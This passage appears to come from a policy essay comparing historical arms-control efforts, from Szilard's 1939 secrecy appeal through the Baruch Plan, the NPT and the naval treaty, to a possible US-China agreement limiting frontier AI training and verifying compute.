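Plan A tries to avoid the problem by giving up secrecy. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that everyone could see anything an AI researcher could see, including training code and experimental results. Inspectors would have little left to steal. The AI Futures Project also accepts the risk of attack and wants each country to be able to destroy the other's computing power. But publication would help anyone with hidden chips, and the United States would have to give up its lead in algorithms.

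Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which each country would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. Cheating would be less rewarding because the agreement would forbid only secrecy. Daley thinks it could work if neither country expected a small lead to become permanent. If the leading country did expect this, it would not want to warn its rival.

Governments could test the verification equipment before they agreed on any limit. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and organised attempts to defeat the checks. American and Chinese engineers could spend a year trying to cheat in a shared data centre with no valuable models in it. Both governments would then know how often the checks failed, and how much confidential information they revealed, before relying on the checks for national security.

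## Appeals and agreements that did not stop weapons programmes

This section describes attempts by rivals, between 1939 and 2026, to hold back dangerous technologies without reliable ways of checking on one another. None stopped the programmes that mattered most, but they failed in different ways, and some of the reasons apply to AI better than others.

### Szilard's request for silence, 1939

Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, asked colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission, which German chemists had discovered a few weeks before. If each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction might power a bomb. Under Szilard's proposal, research would continue, but journals would delay printing papers and record their dates so that nobody lost credit. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts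 privately to keep them from Germany.

According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the secrecy plan nearly worked. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, disliked secrecy but went along with his colleagues. A group in Washington promised to cooperate, and British physicists expected their journals to do the same. Only two teams were then doing the crucial experiment, one at Columbia and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie.

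Joliot refused, cabling in April that the idea was reasonable but came too late because the American press had already reported similar work in Washington. Szilard replied that the Washington team had seen only a harmless side effect, but Joliot still chose to publish, so the press report was probably not his main reason. His team later recalled that he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact proposed by two refugees. The team also feared losing funding for nuclear power research if someone else published first, and thought a bomb was many years away.

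The French paper of 22 April estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

Physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission only when war broke out in September 1939, and American physicists set up their own censorship in mid-1940. One result the Americans withheld was that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for reactors. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly and switched to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

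In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that nuclear articles had vanished from foreign journals. He correctly concluded from this alone that Western scientists were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to do the same, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The letter's influence is easy to overstate, because Soviet spies had learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, as Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies*. A note in the Wilson Center's digital archive credits both scientists and spies for the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943.

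If an AI laboratory paused its work and stopped publishing, it would look from abroad much like a laboratory that had made a breakthrough. A pause therefore reassures others only if they can see that it is happening. Szilard's plan also failed because one laboratory did not take part. A similar pact on AI would need many more laboratories to join, including companies that attract customers by publishing their models.

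### What the Baruch Plan offered

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer grew out of a report by a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote most of it.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that inspections would not be enough, because the same uranium and many of the same plants could serve power stations or bombs. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own all uranium from the mine onwards and run every dangerous plant. The Authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have some too. The report also relied on treating uranium so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe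 (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that this is technically impossible, though people believed in it at the time.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to simply deliver someone else's report. OSTI's *International control*, a US government history, explains that Acheson and Lilienthal had deliberately left punishments out of it to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch added them and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. He also wanted a survey of uranium resources, including the Soviet Union's, as the first step.

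The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal five days later.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June | Gromyko's proposal, 19 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bombs | Handed over at the end | Given up once controls worked | Destroyed within three months |
| Uranium and plants | The authority owns the uranium and the dangerous plants | The authority runs dangerous plants; private companies mine and refine | Left to each country, with two UN committees |
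| Punishment | Not mentioned | Certain, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not mentioned | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered less than he thought. Critics pointed out at the time that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Council had voted. The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union could bargain only with the secrecy of its research and of its uranium reserves. The plan asked it to reveal both before the United States gave up any bombs. The United States could then have withdrawn, knowing where the Soviet facilities were. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs in the meantime.

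Gromyko's terms would have required the United States to disarm in three months with no reliable way to find out what the Soviet Union was building.

Both countries kept working on nuclear weapons during the negotiations. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and the Soviet Union started its first reactor on 25 December. A few days later, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the two countries' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

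### Whether a better offer could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks faced so many obstacles that removing one or two would not have saved them. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Stalin also opposed foreign inspectors, with some reason. They could have located Soviet plants for American bombers, and several American generals and columnists openly favoured a preventive attack. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

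In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines cables from Stalin's papers that make the Soviet position look more flexible. Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system on 9 November 1946, after a physicist advising the Soviet delegation complained that his country seemed to oppose verification altogether. Holloway sees the change mainly as a way to win the public argument, since nothing in the cables shows that Stalin wanted an agreement or thought one possible.

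American officials were not trying very hard either. By mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in the talks and continued them for propaganda. Most officials expected the American monopoly to last for many years, but Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime research, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. If Truman's advisers had believed the forecast, they would have had a stronger reason to bargain while the monopoly lasted.

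Washington could have offered to stop making bombs while the uranium survey went on. That would have answered *Pravda*'s complaint, and Stalin's reply would have been informative. But he probably would have refused, because he wanted a bomb and would not have let inspectors confirm that he had stopped building one. Zaidi and Dafoe think much larger changes might have led to an agreement, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough equality between the two countries' forces. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

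### A halt to tests that nobody wrote down

The next attempt was much more limited. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if others did. The United States and Britain completed their own tests and offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in early November and then stopped too.

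The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years from 1958, although they signed no agreement and admitted no inspectors. Nobody had defined what counted as a test. American scientists at Los Alamos carried out dozens of experiments with tiny nuclear reactions, each releasing less energy than a pound of explosive, and their government decided that these were not tests.

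The understanding had weakened before the Soviet Union ended it in 1961. President Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France had never agreed to stop, and it tested four bombs between February 1960 and April 1961. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume that autumn. Sakharov objected in a note, and Khrushchev scolded him publicly. Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The Soviet Union announced its decision at the end of August, tested a bomb on 1 September and exploded more than 50 in about two months, including the largest ever. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion.

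Khrushchev blamed the French tests and Western threats over Berlin. The Berlin crisis probably influenced him, but his designers also had new warheads to test, and the Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles.

The halt did not cover production, and the American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,000 in 1961. A pause on AI training that still allowed chip purchases and research would have the same gap. Suppose a country doubles its stock of chips each year during a two-year pause, while better methods cut the computation needed for training to a third each year. Its first training run afterwards could use four times as many chips, each achieving nine times as much, making the run effectively 36 times as large as the last one before the pause. A rival that had also stopped buying chips and doing research would be far behind.

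### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 clearly banned developing, making and stockpiling germ weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. But the treaty provided for no inspections, and a country that suspected cheating could only complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the weapons programme it banned. From about 1973 they hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that also made ordinary drugs and vaccines. They denied that the programme existed, so they gave no reason for it, but historians have suggested several. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible, many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and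 the Soviet Union was unlikely to be caught.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the site. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had breached the Biological Weapons Convention.

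Biopreparat's record is discouraging for anyone who hopes that whistleblowers will expose a secret AI project. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said it employed more than 30,000 people. If there was an even chance that at least one of them would reveal everything in the 16 years before Pasechnik defected, and they acted independently, each person's chance of doing so was only about 0.0023%, or one in 43,000. Most of the staff probably did not know the whole purpose of their work, but even if only 1,000 did, each of them had only a 0.07% chance of revealing it. However, American AI researchers can travel and speak to foreigners much more easily than Soviet citizens could, and Chinese researchers are somewhere in between.

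Biopreparat's civilian work makes it the closest of these cases to AI. A fermenter can grow vaccine bacteria one month and anthrax the next, just as a data centre can switch from serving customers to forbidden training. Cheating could have very different consequences, though. Nixon could risk being deceived because American nuclear weapons would still deter a germ attack, but advanced AI might remove that protection.

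### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person deciding. They met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

By the autumn of 2026 most countries wanted rules on AI weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October. Peru's ambassador suggested starting negotiations and completing a draft protocol by 2028, and a clear majority at the November conference supported the idea.

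Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows what happened to the wording. He works for a group that wants a treaty, but his account is specific:

- Delegates began with a plan to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol.
- By Friday night the protocol had become an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
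- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions had gone.

Countries now have until 2028 to draft an agreement on autonomous weapons, but they have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States largely prefers to leave controls to each country under existing law, according to a *Guardian* story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that both countries want more freedom to develop the weapons.

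American plans support that explanation. Seven weeks before the conference, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In October he asked for $50 billion to mass-produce autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Nine days after the Geneva talks ended, the Pentagon set deadlines for the new command in an internal memo. The command is supposed to start operating by October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

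The consensus rule let the countries building these weapons block any negotiations on limiting them. Washington and Beijing could avoid that problem on frontier AI by agreeing between themselves. Each would still have a veto, but only two governments would need persuading.

### What the failures have in common, and how AI differs

| | Did the order of steps favour the leader? | Could anyone check? | Was the country or group that refused or cheated already building? |
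|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | No | Yes, by reading the journals | It was researching reactors, not a bomb |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | Only after admitting inspectors | Yes |
| Test halt, 1958–61 | No | Large explosions, but not preparations | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | No; the United States had already stopped | No | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons, 2013–26 | The talks never got that far | Countries agreed no method | Yes |

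Of these efforts, only the Baruch Plan was seriously damaged by an order of steps that favoured the leader. The problem was hard to solve in 1946 because the United States had bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so they could not take an equal first step. The United States and China both have data centres and strong models, so they could admit inspectors on the same day. American proposals on AI still resemble Baruch's in preserving the leader's advantage, and Beijing objects to this much as *Pravda* did.

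Weak verification was a more common problem. Acheson and Lilienthal proposed to solve it by putting the dangerous industry under international ownership. In 1946 uranium had few civilian uses, so an authority could have taken over the mines without most people noticing. Today it would have to take over the chip factories and the largest data centres, which serve customers everywhere and belong to some of the world's most valuable companies. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog essay on what the Baruch Plan suggests for AI, concludes that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. But private ownership helps inspectors, because companies report their spending to investors and their staff move to competitors and talk, which Stalin's scientists could not do. This would help China monitor the United States more than it would help the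 United States monitor China.

In four of the five cases, the state that refused or cheated was already building weapons. The same is true of both AI powers, but much of what they build earns money from ordinary customers. A limit on the most capable models would leave their companies with most of their current business, whereas a ban on bombs would have left Stalin's programme with almost nothing. But those companies can also lobby against any limit that threatens their growth, and no such industry existed in 1946.

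Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. A country that was behind could therefore build enough to feel safe before discussing limits. Because AI keeps improving, a government that waits until it feels safe may never be ready to negotiate.

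## Agreements and pressure that did stop or cap programmes

Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil worked on technology that could have given them nuclear weapons, and none of them has nuclear weapons today. Great powers have also accepted limits on battleships, nuclear tests and missile defences, and some of these limits lasted for decades. None ended a rivalry, and the great powers usually moved their efforts to something the limits did not cover.

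### The bargain of 1968

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, while every other member promised not to make or acquire any. In return, the others would get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than 190 countries have signed.

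Each member without nuclear weapons accepts inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that it is keeping the promise. The country declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and the plants record every delivery, transfer and loss. Inspectors count fuel rods, weigh containers and take samples to see whether the material matches the records. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. If material is missing and the country cannot explain why, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

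The IAEA tries to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which it puts at 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 8 of plutonium. This is difficult at a large plant. If it separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Auditors of large data centres would face the same problem.

For its first two decades the system mainly checked what countries had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, the victors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had a secret weapons programme. Iraq was less than a year from a possible test, according to the CSIS essay *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* The IAEA then began checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Since 1997 it has asked countries to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and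 access to more places. Even so, the agency largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

### Kennedy's fear and the nine nuclear states

In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, President Kennedy (1963) said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them then, and nine do today. Kennedy was describing a fear while defending his efforts to ban nuclear tests. His fear did not come true, but that does not show what prevented it, though people often credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

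The rate at which countries built nuclear weapons is a better guide to the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Six countries, counting Israel, had the bomb by then, or about one every four years since 1945. Only four have built one since, or about one every 14 years. They are India, South Africa (which later gave its weapons up), Pakistan and North Korea. Other changes may also have slowed the spread. The United States had promised to protect many countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb, and suppliers tightened their export rules in the 1970s.

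These causes are hard to separate because countries choose whether to join the treaty. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries will pursue a bomb whatever they sign. If the other 80 join along with 5 of those 20, about 6% of members will pursue a bomb, compared with all of the non-members, even though the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour.

Statistical studies disagree on whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 such studies, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

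In 2016 Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to isolate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by matching members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty works, but it isn't proof, because governments that want a bomb hide the fact, and two countries that look alike in the data may have had different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result.

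The treaty therefore probably helped, mainly by making cheating easier to notice. It has no enforcement mechanism of its own. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains how the United States and the Soviet Union enforced it together by coercing the countries that held out. They could do this only because most other countries complied voluntarily in return for the treaty's benefits.

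A treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would suit Washington and Beijing better than a limit on themselves, since it would restrain other countries while letting both keep building. China joined the NPT in 1992 as one of the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. But the two governments would have to cooperate, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power rivalry is already weakening the nuclear system.

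### Pressure from a protector

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began to doubt American protection in 1970, when the Nixon administration decided to withdraw about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. In late 1974 he authorised work on a nuclear bomb. Park wanted bombs by 1977, according to an American report described in Burr (2017), *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs like the one that destroyed Nagasaki.

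South Korea had to buy the plant abroad, which exposed the programme and gave other countries a way to stop it. Canada would sell South Korea a reactor only if Seoul ratified the NPT, and Park ratified it in April 1975. A French official said France would not object if South Korea cancelled the plant, as long as the French company recovered its costs.

An American memo published by the National Security Archive recommends warning Seoul that it would lose $249 million in credits for its second American-built power reactor. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* describes an approach that combined such a threat with an offer of support. South Korea refused at first, protesting that Japan was allowed to do the same thing. It ended the talks with France in January 1976, and Park suspended the weapons programme that December. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, agreed with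 his Canadian counterpart that the allies had dealt it a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

That was too confident, because some related work continued and missile development resumed in September 1977. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, also doubt that threats were the main reason Park gave way. They put more weight on signs that the United States would fight for South Korea. After North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border in August 1976, Washington sent warships and flew B-52 bombers on daily practice runs. Park's team of about fifty bomb designers had also made little progress, which probably helped.

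South Korea has not built a bomb in the fifty years since then, but it kept the skills. Burr cites South Korean estimates from about 2017 that the country could make a testable device in six to nine months.

Taiwan gave in to American pressure more often but less completely. American officials confronted its government over secret nuclear work in 1976, 1977 and 1978 (Burr 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*). Each time, the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, gave a firmer promise. He complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* credits the IAEA with a vital part in uncovering the work.

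In January 1988 the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, one of the agents the CIA had recruited inside the programme, disappeared while on holiday. American officials then visited the institute and found a laboratory for handling highly radioactive material, which broke Taiwan's earlier promises. They made Taiwan dismantle the laboratory and shut down its research reactor. Stopping the programme took more than a decade of promises, inspections and spying, even though Taiwan depended on the United States for its survival.

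Bell (2023) adds West Germany and Sweden to the countries that scholars say the United States talked or forced out of nuclear programmes. The United States could probably put similar pressure on an ally's AI programme, since South Korea, Japan and the Gulf states depend on American chip designs much as South Korea depended on American reactors. But neither the United States nor China has a protector, so nobody can put this kind of pressure on the two leading programmes.

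### Rivals that inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil stopped largely by reassuring each other. Both had military governments in the 1970s and rejected the NPT as unfair. Each secretly learned to enrich uranium, which Argentina announced in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. Historians disagree about whether either had decided to build a bomb, though the Brazilian military had dug a deep shaft that looked suitable for testing one.

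In 1987 Argentina's civilian president, Raúl Alfonsín, showed his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, around the Argentine enrichment plant, and Sarney returned the invitation the following year. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, to account for all their nuclear material. It sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, and the IAEA also inspects both countries. The two countries had inspected each other for several years before Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

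The arrangement has lasted 35 years, even though Brazil kept some of its technology secret. It put screens around its uranium-enrichment centrifuges, so inspectors had to work mainly from what went in and came out. A similar compromise might let AI inspectors measure a data centre's power use and network traffic without seeing a model's weights.

Argentina and Brazil had some advantages that the United States and China lack. They had not fought each other since 1852, and their new civilian presidents wanted more control over their own armed forces. Neither expected the other to gain lasting dominance. The United States and China could still copy their first step by visiting each other's data centres, which would require little of them and would not commit them to anything.

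### Caps between great powers

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large American warships, many of them unfinished, if Britain and Japan scrapped some of theirs. The Washington Naval Treaty followed in February 1922. It limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers in these proportions:

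United States 5 : Britain 5 : Japan 3 : France 1.75 : Italy 1.75

Japan accepted a lower cap than the United States and Britain because an unlimited race would probably have left it further behind. The American economy was much larger than Japan's, and the cap kept the American fleet well below what the country could afford. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortified bases across much of the western Pacific.

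This is a useful precedent for AI because an unequal cap can favour the country that is behind. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China. If both agreed to freeze the American total and let China build up to three-fifths of it, China could have more than five times its current computing power. Beijing would have a reason to accept such a ratio, but Washington would have less reason to offer it unless it expected to lose its advantage in chips anyway.

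The naval treaty slowed the building of battleships but moved some of the competition to cruisers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so all five navies built cruisers of about that size. The United States, Britain and Japan did not agree to cap those until 1930. By then many Japanese naval officers resented the ratios. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits expired at the end of 1936, and Japan went on to build the largest battleships in history.

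The test ban treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute over inspections by banning only tests that countries could detect from far away. It covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, which spread radioactive debris or produce signals that distant instruments can pick up. It did not ban underground tests. More than 90 governments had signed by the time Kennedy urged the Senate to approve it that September.

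The three original parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, have not tested in the atmosphere since. France and China did not join and continued testing there until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop weapons development. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, most of them underground and after 1963.

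Like the test ban, a ban on very large training runs would cover what others can see and allow smaller experiments. The test ban reduced fallout because the visible tests caused it. A limit on large training runs would be as effective only if those runs caused most of the danger. Kaplan's figures make that doubtful, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below the threshold that American states use.

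The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, which a 1974 protocol cut to one site. Both governments feared that if one side could shoot down missiles, the other would build more of them. They monitored each other by satellite and promised not to interfere with this monitoring. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and took the radar down.

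The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, partly because missile defences did not work well. The United States closed its only defence site in 1976, within months of finishing it. The United States and the Soviet Union competed instead by fitting more warheads to each missile. As defences improved and North Korea developed missiles, American leaders came to want defences that the treaty forbade, and the United States withdrew in June 2002.

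New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that Trump declined a Russian proposal to respect the treaty's main limits for another year and said he wanted a format that included China.

### Where inspections were not enough

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and by 1992 inspectors had found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts. It agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, until the United States accused it of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries had known about the danger for over a decade, but none was willing to risk a war in which North Korean artillery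 could have hit Seoul.

Iran agreed in 2015 to strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying, but Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. An agreement can therefore fail even when inspections work and the restrained country complies.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The attack destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but it ended inspections there. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a newer plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

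After Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June 2026 to end their war, the IAEA's head expected to send inspectors back, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in mid-November Western governments were still asking Iran to let inspectors in. Any AI treaty that relies on bombing data centres as a last resort risks a similar outcome, because an attack might destroy the chips inspectors know about and leave nobody able to look for the rest.

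The dispute over Iran also helped cause the NPT's review conference to fail in May. It was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

### Which conditions AI meets

| Case | Could others see a breach? | Were the parties near parity? | What did the restrained side get? | Who could punish it? | Did its military still want the weapon? |
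|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, most members, since 1970 | Usually, through inspections | No | Nuclear technology, and similar promises from neighbours | The superpowers and the Security Council | Mostly not |
| South Korea, 1976 | Yes; it had to buy a plant abroad | No | Protection and reactor credits | The United States | Yes |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Yes, with inspectors and a spy | No | Protection and nuclear cooperation | The United States | Some officers and scientists did |
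| Argentina and Brazil, since 1991 | Yes, through mutual inspection | Yes | The same promise from its rival | Mainly each other | Some officers did |
| Naval treaty, 1922–36 | Mostly; battleships take years to build | No | For Japan, a cap on richer rivals | The other navies, by building more | Yes, in Japan |
| Test ban, since 1963 | Yes, from a distance | Roughly | Less fallout, and freedom to test underground | Each other, by resuming tests | Yes |
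| Missile defence treaty, 1972–2002 | Yes, by satellite | Yes | The same limit on its rival | Each other, by building defences or missiles | Not strongly until defences improved |
| North Korea, left the NPT in 2003 | Yes | No | Fuel oil and a promise of reactors | Nobody willing to risk war | Yes |
| Iran, 2015–18 | Yes | No | Relief from sanctions, which ended in 2018 | The United States and Israel | Disputed |

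AI partly meets the first condition. Governments can see large data centres but not what the chips inside are doing, and they would probably miss a small research project. An agreement signed now would have to cover only what governments can detect, as the test ban did. A broader one would have to wait for better monitoring equipment.

The United States and China are only months apart in the quality of their models but far apart in computing power. The naval treaty suggests that unequal computing power need not prevent a deal, as long as the weaker side expects to do worse without one. China may not expect that, because its chip industry is growing quickly.

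Neither government has publicly offered the other anything substantial in return for restraint, so AI does not yet meet the third condition. That would be the easiest condition to meet. Washington could offer access to chips or a cap on its own computing power, and either country could offer to open its data centres to inspection if the other did the same.

Most third countries cannot build advanced AI without imported chips, so they could be punished by cutting off their supply. The United States and China could punish each other mainly by resuming AI development at full speed. A similar threat helped sustain the missile defence treaty for three decades, partly because neither side could have won a nuclear war by cheating for a year or two. The threat would be much weaker if a country expected a year of secret AI development to put it permanently ahead.

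The military condition is the furthest from being met. The Pentagon is creating a command for autonomous warfare, and Chinese planners have good reason to want the same abilities. But neither military has much use for a system that ignores its orders, which is another reason for limits to start with AI that improves itself without human control. Officers might give up such AI more readily than drones or hacking tools, as the United States and the Soviet Union gave up missile defences that did not work.

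An AI agreement would also need to be revised much faster than these treaties were. Eight years passed between the naval treaty and the first cap on cruiser numbers. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a limit on computation left unchanged for eight years would allow training runs more than 6,000 times as effective as when it was set.
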